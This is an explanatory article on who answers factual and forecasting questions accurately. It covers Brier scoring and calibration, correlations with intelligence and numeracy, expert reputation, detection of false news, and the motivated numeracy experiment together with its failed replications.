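# Intelligence, Expertise and Accuracy: Who Gets Factual and Forecasting Questions Right

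## How accuracy, intelligence and expertise are measured

Psychologists and statisticians have studied how well people answer factual questions and predict events since the early twentieth century. Much of this work concerns recognised experts and people who score high on intelligence tests. Both groups should do better than others, because experts start with more evidence and people who reason well make fewer mistakes with it. How far this holds depends on the kind of question, and researchers disagree partly because they measure different things under the same name.

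Much of the data comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same future events and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a tournament between five university-based teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on the most accurate of these teams, the Good Judgment Project.

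### Three types of question

Some questions have a known answer. The tournament's entrance tests included true-or-false items such as "Azerbaijan and Armenia have formally settled their border dispute", which anyone could mark with a reference book. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested life scientists partly on experimental results that the researchers knew but nobody had yet published, so the participants had to estimate them.

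Forecasts can be marked once the outcome is known, provided that the question was worded precisely. One of the tournament's questions, from November 2011, was whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 31, 2012. For a question about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China, the organisers defined the word as at least 20 infections and five deaths. Older forecasts are often less precise. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contrasts a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility with wide access would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether the 1964 forecast came true depends on what counts as a central facility.

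Other questions have no agreed answer key, such as what sentence a crime deserves, how good a film is, or how a policy affected wages when economists still disagree about it. To score people on such questions, researchers often have only the majority view of specialists to use as a key. Using that key to test whether specialists are right would be circular, because it consists of what most of them believe.

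### Scoring a probability

For a question with a known answer, a researcher can count correct responses or measure how far an estimate lands from the truth. A forecast of 75% is harder to mark, because it is neither right nor wrong about a single event. The usual solution comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging", that is, by announcing something other than what they believed. His formula is

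Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here fᵢⱼ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome j of question i, Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of questions. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance of happening and a 25% chance of not happening, and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, for being certain and wrong.

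Because the score squares each error, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. The table shows how four forecasts would score on an event whose true chance is 75%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.42 |
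| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |

A forecaster who believes 75% but reports 100%, and is right three times out of four, gets an average Brier score no better than that of someone who always says 50%. The Brier score is "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

Brier scores are easy to misread. Many statisticians count only the "it happens" half of a two-outcome question, so their scores run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) uses this halved scale and describes several errors that are common in medicine and also apply to forecasting. One error is expecting a perfect forecaster to score 0. If an event truly has a 50% chance, the best possible forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25 on the halved scale whether or not the event happens.

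Comparing scores across different sets of questions is a related error. Hoessly calculates that if the true chance is 10% and a forecaster says 20%, the mistake raises (worsens) the score by 0.01 on average. Moving a perfect forecaster from events with a 10% chance to events with a 20% chance raises the average score by 0.07, seven times as much, with no loss of skill. Luck also affects scores. In simulations with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect forecasts on 300 events usually scored between 0.144 and 0.190, while forecasts that were off by up to 20 percentage points scored between 0.156 and 0.203. Those ranges mostly overlap, so a small gap between two people who answered different questions is very little evidence of a difference in skill.

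Participants in the IARPA tournament chose which questions to answer, so they could have scored well by picking easy ones. Mellers and colleagues therefore standardised scores within each question to compare each forecaster's accuracy with that of others who answered the same question. The average participant's raw score was 0.30 on Brier's 0 to 2 scale, whereas spreading probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

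### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they use. Calibration is a property of a whole record of forecasts, not of a single forecast.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Brier's paper gives an example of ten forecasts, where it rained on three of the occasions. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell the rainy occasions from the dry ones. That forecaster would score 0.42. The real forecasts, which gave high probabilities on some occasions and low ones on others, scored better, at 0.19.

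The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split a Brier score into parts that separate these qualities. In the version in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), which uses the halved scale,

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

where ȳ is the share of events that happened. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and how often the events then occurred. Resolution measures how far the forecaster sorted events into groups with really different frequencies. The last term depends only on the events. For the constant 30% forecast the first two terms are zero and the last is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which doubles to the 0.42 above.

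A forecaster can also badly overrate the chance of rain but still tell wet periods from dry ones. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier reports, it rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, and only 50% of the time when the stated chance was 80% or more. Overrating the chance of rain is easier to correct than failing to tell wet periods from dry ones, because anyone who knows the forecaster's record can adjust the numbers downwards.

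### Reading a correlation

Most findings about who is accurate are reported as a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means that two measurements have no linear relation, and an r of 1 means that they lie exactly on a rising straight line. Lower Brier scores indicate greater accuracy, so a negative correlation between test scores and Brier scores means that people who did better on the test tended to be more accurate.

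A correlation of 0.2 is hard to picture, but there is a convenient translation. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, considered two people picked at random and the probability that whoever is higher on one trait is also higher on the other. If both traits are normally distributed (the familiar bell curve), that probability is

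1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula above can be derived geometrically. The differences between two people's scores on the two traits are also normally distributed, with the same correlation r. Their signs behave like the signs of a randomly pointing arrow's coordinates along two axes separated by an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The coordinates have opposite signs only if the arrow falls into one of two wedges, each of width θ, in a circle of 2π. So the two traits rank the pair in opposite orders with probability θ/π, and in the same order with probability 1 − θ/π, which equals the formula.

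| Correlation r | Higher scorer is also more accurate | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 3 to 1 |

The correlation between fathers' and sons' heights, for example, is 0.40, which means that if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son (Wuensch 2015, *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*).

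These figures are for random pairs of people, whose scores are usually not far apart. The odds are better for people at opposite extremes. At r = 0.2, someone two standard deviations above average on a test (roughly the top 2%) would be more accurate than someone two standard deviations below average about 72% of the time. Measured correlations tend to be too low when a test is unreliable or when everyone in the sample is similar, and researchers sometimes correct for this.

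### What intelligence tests measure

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. The psychologist Charles Spearman explained this pattern with a single common factor, general intelligence, or g. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that g typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of such tests.

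Researchers disagree about what g is. The common view is that it reflects a real general ability, which causes people to do well or badly on tests of all kinds. Conway and colleagues think g is a by-product of different tests drawing on overlapping sets of mental processes, especially those that control attention. The overlap produces the correlations between test scores, even though no single process is common to all the tests. This dispute matters a lot for explaining why some people are more accurate, but hardly at all for predicting who will be, since the correlation is the same on either view.

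The usual hierarchy places broader and narrower abilities below g, and two of them recur in research on accuracy. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems. Psychologists often test it with Raven's matrices, which are grids of abstract figures with one missing. The test-taker uses the pattern to choose the figure that completes the grid. Crystallised intelligence is the store of learned knowledge and vocabulary, and the standard measure is a vocabulary test. A general-knowledge quiz measures something very close to crystallised intelligence, so quiz scores are bound to show some correlation with it.

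Numeracy, or skill with quantities and probabilities, has its own tests. *Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012) presents the Berlin Numeracy Test. In its hardest item, 20% of the mushrooms in a forest are red. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% chance. How likely is a poisonous mushroom to be red? Out of 100 mushrooms, 4 of the 20 red ones are poisonous, and so are 4 of the other 80, so the answer is 50%. Mellers and colleagues gave their forecasters three easier numeracy items, and between 86% and 93% of people got each one right, so the scores barely differentiated the forecasters.

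The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of problems whose intuitive answer is wrong. In one version, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, found that 67% of people said the hammer cost $30 and only 26% gave the right answer, $15.

Researchers disagree about whether the cognitive reflection test is anything more than a maths test. Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, pooled earlier studies and found no sign of a separate reflection factor. Intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69% of the variation in scores. Meyer and colleagues gave 4,407 people both an eight-item reflection test and a maths test of similar difficulty. Scores on the two correlated at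 0.75, but the reflection test better predicted performance on trick questions without numbers. When the researchers told people which items they had got wrong and let them try again, the revised scores behaved more like ordinary maths scores, as you would expect if part of the original difficulty was noticing the trap. The test therefore probably measures something extra, but a high score mostly reflects intelligence and numerical ability.

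Forecasting researchers like all these tests because they are fast. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues point out in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) that a cognitive test gives a score at once, while it can take months or years for events to show who forecast well.

### Three meanings of "expert"

Someone may be called an expert for their credentials (degrees, publications and years in a field), their reputation among colleagues, or their record of accurate answers. Most people assume that these go together. A domain expert in the usual sense is someone with credentials or long experience in the subject, however accurate their answers have been.

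In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler warn against judging expertise by reputation or by the quality of someone's reasoning alone. An astrologer, for example, may reason consistently and eloquently from the positions of the planets without being able to predict events.

In six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, Burgman and colleagues measured the experience, reputation and accuracy of 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants described their background to each other, rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they would do, and then answered five to ten factual questions in their area. Reputation correlated with experience, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. Participants' ratings of themselves also agreed with their colleagues' ratings of them. But the correlation between reputation and accuracy was not statistically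 significant in any workshop, either before or after the group discussed the questions.

This is good evidence that reputation is a much weaker guide than the participants believed, but it doesn't show that reputation is worthless. Each workshop had at most 25 people and ten questions, far too few to detect a modest relation, and after discussion the better-regarded people were closer to the truth in five of the six workshops. The simple average of the six correlations between reputation and accuracy after discussion is about 0.2. By Dunlap's formula, a correlation of that size would make the more respected of two colleagues the more accurate 56% of the time.

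### More accurate than whom?

A reliable difference between groups can be of little use for predicting how two individuals will compare. Suppose that experts are more accurate than laypeople, people with no special training in the subject, by a fifth of a standard deviation. A random expert will then beat a random layperson 56% of the time. If a researcher averages the scores of 50 random people from each group, the experts' average will be better about 84% of the time, and with 500 from each it almost always will be. Averaging people's forecasts before scoring them has a separate benefit, because the average forecast tends to be more accurate than the average individual. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) discusses this "wisdom of crowds" effect. Comparing an expert panel's pooled forecast with one layperson's forecast therefore doesn't separate the effect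 of expertise from the effect of pooling.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. Burgman and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts generally estimated facts in their own field better than laypeople. Mellers and colleagues describe a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which political professionals often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, or even chance. These findings are compatible because laypeople can also do worse than a simple rule.

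One common benchmark is to give every possible answer the same probability. A more demanding one is to state the base rate, the frequency with which such events have happened before. Researchers can build the comparison into the score itself. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) includes the Brier skill score, which is usually 1 minus the ratio of a forecaster's Brier score to that of a naive system. Brier's rain forecasts scored 0.19 and a constant forecast of 30% scored 0.42, which gives a skill score of 0.55. Without such a benchmark, a raw score can make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. If an event happens 10% of the time, saying "10%" on every occasion scores 0.18 on the 0 to 2 scale. A specialist who scored 0.20 on those questions would look much better than the tournament's average of 0.30, but would have done worse than someone who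 always said "10%".

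## Intelligence and factual questions

People who score high on intelligence tests tend to know more facts. The link is strong for broad tests of knowledge and much weaker for a single question, and on a few questions higher scorers do worse.

### How much more high scorers know

More intelligent people tend to know more about personal finance. *The association between intelligence and financial literacy* (Callis, Gerrans and colleagues, 2023) pooled 64 samples with 62,194 people. After a correction for unreliable tests, general intelligence had a correlation of 0.62 with knowledge of matters such as how inflation erodes savings. By Dunlap's formula, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would know more about finance 71% of the time.

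Individual studies vary widely. In a sample of 747 people, a 30-item finance test correlated at 0.63 with tests of vocabulary and analogies. In another sample of 205 people, a popular finance quiz correlated at only 0.17 with the Cognitive Reflection Test, but the quiz has just three questions, so luck affects scores a lot.

The correlation with fluid intelligence is more informative than the one with vocabulary, because solving abstract puzzles requires no financial knowledge. Callis and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.48 for fluid intelligence, the same as for crystallised intelligence. Numeracy had the highest correlation, 0.69. Finance questions often involve arithmetic, so intelligence may help more with them than with questions about, say, music.

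Still, people who know a lot about one subject usually know a lot about others. A German general-knowledge test has 64 questions in 16 areas, from chemistry to music. *Environment-Specific vs. General Knowledge and Their Role in Pro-environmental Behavior* reports a strong general factor across the answers, with little that is specific to each subject.

The advantage looks smaller on difficult questions about current affairs. In *Sorting fact from fiction in a complex world*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues analysed the answers of 3,227 people in Austria, Germany and the UK to a 16-question quiz, mostly about immigration, climate change, science and inequality. Each question had two possible answers, and the average person got 50.5% right, about the same as guessing. The same people took a 12-item version of Raven's matrices. After adjustment for education, age, income and other characteristics,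 people scored 1.1 percentage points higher on the quiz for each extra matrix they solved. At that rate, someone who solved all 12 would score about 13 points higher than someone who solved none, or about two more correct answers out of 16.

That figure also varied by subject, from 1.5 points per matrix for immigration to 0.6 for science. On science questions, more educated people were more likely to follow their existing opinions.

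### Why they know more

The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that people acquire crystallised intelligence by investing fluid intelligence in learning. If so, people who reason well should learn more from the same lessons. Training courses test this well because everyone on a course gets similar teaching. Schmidt and Hunter (2004), quoted in *The IQ Halo effect*, report an average correlation of 0.63 between general mental ability and success in training among more than 82,000 military trainees. The correlation was 0.76 for police and other law enforcement academies. In four other military samples, totalling about 138,000 people, recruits took the ability tests months before anyone measured their performance in training, so the training can't have raised their test scores. However, some recruits probably arrived knowing more than others, and success in training involves more than remembering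 facts.

Studies that follow people over time have found similar results. Ferrer and McArdle found in 2004 that fluid intelligence predicted later growth in academic knowledge. Prior knowledge also helps people learn more. People who know a lot about basketball at the start of a season learn more new facts about it by the end than people who know less.

High scorers also spend longer in education. Schmidt and Hunter describe a 1998 study by Charles Murray that compared brothers, which removes most differences in family wealth and neighbourhood. The brothers with higher test scores got more education on average. This makes it hard to say how much of an educated person's knowledge comes from school. In Cefala and colleagues' quiz, each step up a five-level education scale was associated with a score 2.4 percentage points higher, or 1.8 points after accounting for matrix scores. So reasoning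 ability explains about a quarter of the link between education and quiz scores. Schooling may explain much of the rest, but educated people could also have been more interested in the news regardless of their schooling.

Knowledge also depends on the opportunity to learn. Kvist and Gustafsson found in 2008 that fluid intelligence correlated almost perfectly with g among people with the same opportunities to learn, but at 0.83 when they combined groups with different opportunities. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues found that how much people read explained a large share of the differences in their cultural knowledge, even between people of similar cognitive ability. An avid reader can therefore know more than a more intelligent person who rarely reads.

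Age weakens the link further. Fluid intelligence declines after early adulthood, but *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* describes Cattell's view that crystallised intelligence can keep growing well into adulthood and declines only slowly towards the end of life. A 60-year-old may therefore do worse than a 25-year-old on Raven's matrices but better on a general-knowledge quiz.

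Reasoning also helps people who don't know the answer. Someone guessing between four options has a 25% chance of being right, and ruling out two wrong ones raises it to 50%. Cefala and colleagues describe a quiz question about whether sea levels rose by 8 cm or 18 cm between 1993 and 2019. Few people will have memorised the total, but anyone who knows the sea rose by roughly 3 mm a year can multiply by 26 and choose 8 cm. It's unclear how much this adds to high scorers' advantage, since a correct answer looks the same whether someone remembered it or worked it out.

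The evidence for faster learning is the strongest, because the samples are huge and the trainees had similar lessons. The evidence on schooling and reading is mostly correlational, and people who learn easily may choose to study and read more.

### When ability helps with a question

Averages across a quiz can hide large differences between questions. Psychologists describe these with item response models. The common two-parameter version is

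P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is a person's ability, in standard deviations from the average. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which someone has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer changes with ability.

Under this formula, the odds of a correct answer are P/(1 − P) = exp(a(θ − b)), so each extra standard deviation of ability multiplies the odds by exp(a). The probability rises fastest when θ = b, at a rate of a/4 per standard deviation, so doubling a doubles the gain from a small increase in ability at that point. The table gives the chance of a correct answer to three questions of average difficulty (b = 0).

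| Ability θ | a = 1.5 | a = 0 | a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 50% | 73% |
| −1 | 18% | 50% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | 27% |

When a = 1.5, each standard deviation of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 4.5. Questions about inflation and savings probably have a positive a, because financial knowledge correlates strongly with intelligence. When a = 0, ability makes no difference, as in guessing whether a fair coin landed heads.

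A question has a negative *a* when knowledge or habits that are usually helpful lead to the wrong answer. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, found a mild example for education rather than intelligence. More educated people were slightly more inclined to believe any headline, so they did better on true headlines and slightly worse on false ones.

A question that most people get wrong can still have a positive a. Most people misprice the hammer in the Cognitive Reflection Test problem, but those who get it right tend to be more able, so the question has a high b and a positive a.

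The two-parameter model assumes that when a is positive, people of very low ability almost never answer correctly. On a true-or-false question, they would be right about half the time by guessing. After allowing for guessing, a question with a = 1.5 and b = 0 gives someone one standard deviation below average a 59% chance of answering correctly and someone one standard deviation above average a 91% chance. This 32-point gap is half the size of the one in the table, which is one reason ability looks less useful in quizzes with two options per question.

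Test designers usually discard questions with a low or negative a, because those questions don't help to rank test-takers. Correlations between intelligence and scores on polished knowledge tests therefore probably overstate how much intelligence helps with questions picked at random.

### True and false news

Most people can tell true headlines from false ones fairly well. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 people from 40 countries. In 298 of 303 comparisons, participants rated true news as more accurate than news fact-checkers had found false. The average gap was 1.12 standard deviations.

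Counting how many false headlines someone rejects is a poor measure of this skill, because someone who calls every headline false will reject all the false ones and all the true ones too. Signal detection theory separates discrimination ability from response bias. It places every headline on a scale of how true it seems to a reader, who calls it true if it falls above some threshold. Discrimination ability is the distance between the average true headline and the average false one, while response bias depends on where the reader puts the threshold. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that an intervention that seemed to help people spot misinformation had instead made them more inclined to call any headline false.

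Sultan and colleagues applied this method to 256,337 judgments by 11,561 Americans in 31 studies. Participants judged 68% of headlines correctly, and their accuracy was almost the same for true and false ones. Of the traits in the main analysis, performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test was most strongly linked to discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Discrimination averaged 1.19, and it was 0.66 higher for people one standard deviation above average on the test than for people one standard deviation below. High scorers were also somewhat more inclined to call headlines false. For a typical reader and headline, these estimates imply the following accuracy.

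| Cognitive Reflection Test score | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 69% right | 64% right |
| One standard deviation above average | 74% right | 81% right |

A study that used only false headlines would show a gap of 17 points, which would exaggerate high scorers' advantage in judging news, because the average gap across true and false headlines is about 11 points. The reflection test is also an indirect measure of intelligence. In 8 of the 31 studies nobody had taken it, so the researchers filled in average scores.

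Later work supports the link with discrimination more clearly than the link with disbelief. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tested people on political claims in one study and on claims about COVID-19 vaccines in another. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection discriminated better in both, but none of the 15 traits measured had a robust link with the threshold for believing a claim. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* also reports that high scorers on the reflection test discriminated better and were no more inclined to disbelieve claims. Their advantage was about the same under time pressure, so it can't come only from taking longer to think. They may know more or notice better clues.

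Whether people in general appear too sceptical of news depends partly on how researchers ask. Pfänder and Altay found that people doubted true news a little more than they believed false news, by 0.32 standard deviations. The gap was about 0.5 in studies with a four-point accuracy scale and about 0.2 in those with a yes-or-no question. Sultan and colleagues, who converted all answers to "true" or "false", found no overall bias.

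The evidence on education conflicts. Sultan and colleagues found no clear link between education and the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but education predicted higher scores in the quiz that Cefala and colleagues gave in Europe. The results may differ because school probably does more to help people estimate a country's Muslim population than to help them recognise an invented headline. In the American studies, older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, as one would expect if accumulated knowledge helps. However, older people who join online studies may be unusually good with the internet.

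Intelligence also seems to help people correct their mistakes. Scientific American describes an experiment in which people rated the character of a fictitious person. Those with low scores on a cognitive test were still influenced by information about the person after learning that it was false. Cefala and colleagues had people retake their quiz with a hint for each question, and told them each hint had a 75% chance of being right. Following every hint would have given an average score of 12 out of 16, but the average rose only from 8.1 to 9.3. People with higher matrix scores were more willing to change their answers.

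### Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience

People who score well on cognitive tests seem less likely to accept false conspiracy claims. *Individual Differences in Belief in Fake News about Election Fraud* found that people with higher Cognitive Reflection Test scores believed fewer false headlines about the 2020 US presidential election, even after controlling for political views, trust in the media and general conspiracy beliefs. Having a college degree made no significant difference.

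A general tendency to explain events by secret plots, which psychologists call conspiracy mentality, also goes with poor judgment of other claims. Hubeny and colleagues found that people with a stronger conspiracy mentality were worse at telling true claims from false ones, about both politics and vaccines. These people weren't reliably more or less inclined to believe claims overall, so general distrust doesn't explain their errors. The researchers had expected them to favour claims that suited their side, but did not find this. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, which used a national survey, likewise links conspiracy mentality to worse detection of false news. People who enjoy thinking hard did better, though they aren't necessarily better at thinking.

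*Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* found that belief in pseudoscience was the factor most closely tied to poor discrimination between true and false health claims, though the effects were modest. Such correlations are partly circular because the questionnaire and the test partly measure the same beliefs. Someone who believes in secret plots will find a headline about a stolen election plausible, and someone who believes in pseudoscience will accept more false health claims. The link with cognitive reflection is better evidence that ability matters, because reflection questions, such as working out the price of a hammer, have nothing to do with elections or vaccines. But it doesn't show that better reasoning is what protects people, since high scorers also tend to know more.

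## Why ability helps less on politically charged questions

Americans on the left and right disagree about some matters of fact, such as whether humans are causing climate change. On several issues, these disagreements are largest among people who know a lot and reason well. If ignorance or poor reasoning caused the disagreements, they should be smallest among those people. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) lists surveys that found this pattern for climate change, fracking, vaccine safety and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), for example, found that political opponents with more education and scientific knowledge were further apart on climate change and human evolution.

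The law professor Dan Kahan argues that able people use their ability to defend their side. Most factual questions have no sides to defend. Americans don't split along party lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for instance. But some beliefs become signs of group membership. Being wrong about climate change does an individual almost no harm, because one person's opinion doesn't affect the climate, but disagreeing with friends and colleagues about it can lose that person their trust. It can therefore be in someone's interest to believe what their group believes, and good reasoners are better at finding support for it. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. It is a kind of motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach.

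### The motivated numeracy experiment

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on 1,111 American adults. Each participant saw the results of one invented study and chose which of two conclusions those results supported. In one version, the study was about a new cream for skin rashes.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
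| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Far more people used the cream than didn't, so the right way to read the table is to compare proportions. Of the 298 users, 75% got better (223/298), compared with 84% of the 128 non-users (107/128), so users were more likely to get worse. Most people instead take one of two shortcuts, both of which make the cream seem to work. Some look only at the top row, where 223 people got better and 75 got worse. Others look only at the left column, where 223 users got better compared with 107 non-users.

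Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the correct conclusion was that the cream helped. Two further versions compared crime in cities that had and hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The correct conclusion was that cities with bans were more likely to see crime fall in one version and more likely to see it rise in the other. The arithmetic was the same in all four versions.

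Participants also took a nine-question numeracy test. On the skin cream question, more numerate people did better and party made no real difference. Among people in roughly the top tenth for numeracy, 75% got the skin cream question right, but only 57% got the gun ban question right.

The researchers used a statistical model to compare people who answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who answered three. The table gives the estimated gain in accuracy on the gun-ban versions, in percentage points, with margins of error.

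| | Correct answer suited their side | Correct answer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |

Less numerate partisans were 25 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their side. Among more numerate partisans, the gap was 45 points.

Kahan and colleagues think that people stop at the shortcut when they like its answer. When they dislike the answer, numerate people look again and find the mistake, which less numerate people struggle to do. Less numerate participants did worse than numerate ones even when the correct answer suited them, so participants weren't simply ignoring the data and giving their party's line.

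### What a wider gap can mean

Three different effects of ability could produce the wider gap between able partisans in this experiment, so the gap doesn't show that intelligence makes people worse at political questions. The figures below are invented to illustrate the three effects, and each arrow runs from less able to more able people.

| Effect of ability | Accuracy when the answer suits them | Accuracy when it does not | Gap |
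|---|---|---|---|
| Makes people less accurate on unwelcome answers | 50% → 70% | 40% → 30% | 10 → 40 points |
| Stops helping on unwelcome answers | 50% → 70% | 40% → 40% | 10 → 30 points |
| Helps on both, but unequally | 50% → 70% | 40% → 50% | 10 → 20 points |

It would be better to ask a less able person about an unwelcome fact only if ability made people less accurate. Kahan and colleagues found no sign that it did. They estimated that numeracy gave gains of 3 and 11 points on unwelcome answers, and concluded that this was no meaningful advantage. However, the margins of error are wide enough to allow a gain of 19 points for Republicans and 31 for Democrats, so numeracy may have helped on unwelcome answers as well as welcome ones.

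The evidence that numeracy widened the gap was also fairly weak. The estimate was 20 points, give or take 16, so the true figure could easily have been small.

### Replications

Most attempts to repeat the result have failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. The success was *I'll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019), which studied views of climate change in Australia. One of the failures, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), found that people favoured their own side when reading data, but didn't find that numerate people did so more. A guest post for Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether this study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters also objected that the failed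 replications used small samples that didn't represent typical Americans.

Persson and colleagues tested 3,000 people for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), so sample size is less of a problem, and they committed to their analysis in advance. Yu and Opfer report in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) that the replication found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias. Stagnaro and colleagues classify its results as mixed.

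Yu and Opfer ran the same analysis on their own sample of 1,000 adults. They estimated an odds ratio that would be above 1 if numeracy helped conservatives more than liberals. Kahan's theory predicts a ratio above 1 when the data show gun bans increasing crime, and below 1 when they show bans reducing it. When the data showed an increase, the ratio was 0.69, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction from the prediction. When the data showed a decrease, it was 0.85, which was in the predicted direction but not significant. But participants were right only 49.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, so many of them may not have been trying.

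Stagnaro and colleagues ran the strongest test. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original researchers agreed that such a sample would meet the objection about samples. Each participant saw data on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People showed a clear bias, as they were 9.3 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy about as much when the answer didn't suit their politics (an estimated effect of 0.110) as when it did (0.111).

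On gun control alone, the original pattern was reversed. The less numerate half were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half. The difference between the halves wasn't statistically significant, and only about 470 people saw the gun-control question, slightly fewer than in the original experiment. The null result across all five topics is much more convincing, because about four times as many people answered political questions as in Kahan and colleagues' experiment.

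*Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* also reports that more numerate people were more accurate whether or not the right answer confirmed their views. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, numerate people judged two opposing invented studies more evenly. The results were inconclusive on whether numeracy affected how much people favoured their own view.

Ability seems to make people more accurate without making them much less biased. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak likewise found only a weak link between intelligence and one-sided reasoning, or "myside bias". Kahan and colleagues allow that some disposition separate from numeracy and cognitive reflection could protect people from bias better. One candidate is active open-mindedness, which researchers also use to predict who will forecast well.

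### Prior beliefs

Even where able partisans do disagree more, the reason may be their prior beliefs rather than a wish to defend their side. People with different politics have usually read and heard different things, so they start with different beliefs about the facts. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that the usual experiments can't separate the effect of these beliefs from the effect of wanting one's side to be right.

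Two people with different prior beliefs can judge the same study very differently without either making a mistake. Suppose a study of gun bans is equally likely to be sound, in which case it gives the true answer, or worthless, in which case its result is a coin toss. The study finds that bans reduce crime. Someone who was already 90% sure that bans reduce crime should now think the study is 64% likely to be sound, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. Someone who thought there was only a 10% chance that bans reduce crime should think the study is 17% likely to be sound, since 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17.

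Two people who started at 60% and 40% would end up only about 10 points apart, at roughly 55% and 44%. So if people who know more about politics hold firmer beliefs, they will disagree more about new evidence even if everyone reasons perfectly.

Reading a table is different, because the participants only had to say what the numbers showed. Someone who is sure that gun bans work should still be able to see that a particular data set suggests otherwise. But prior beliefs could affect whether people check their answers. It makes sense to recheck a result that seems very implausible, just as people check a restaurant bill that seems too high. Numerate people would then catch more of their mistakes when an answer surprised them, even if they weren't trying to protect an identity.

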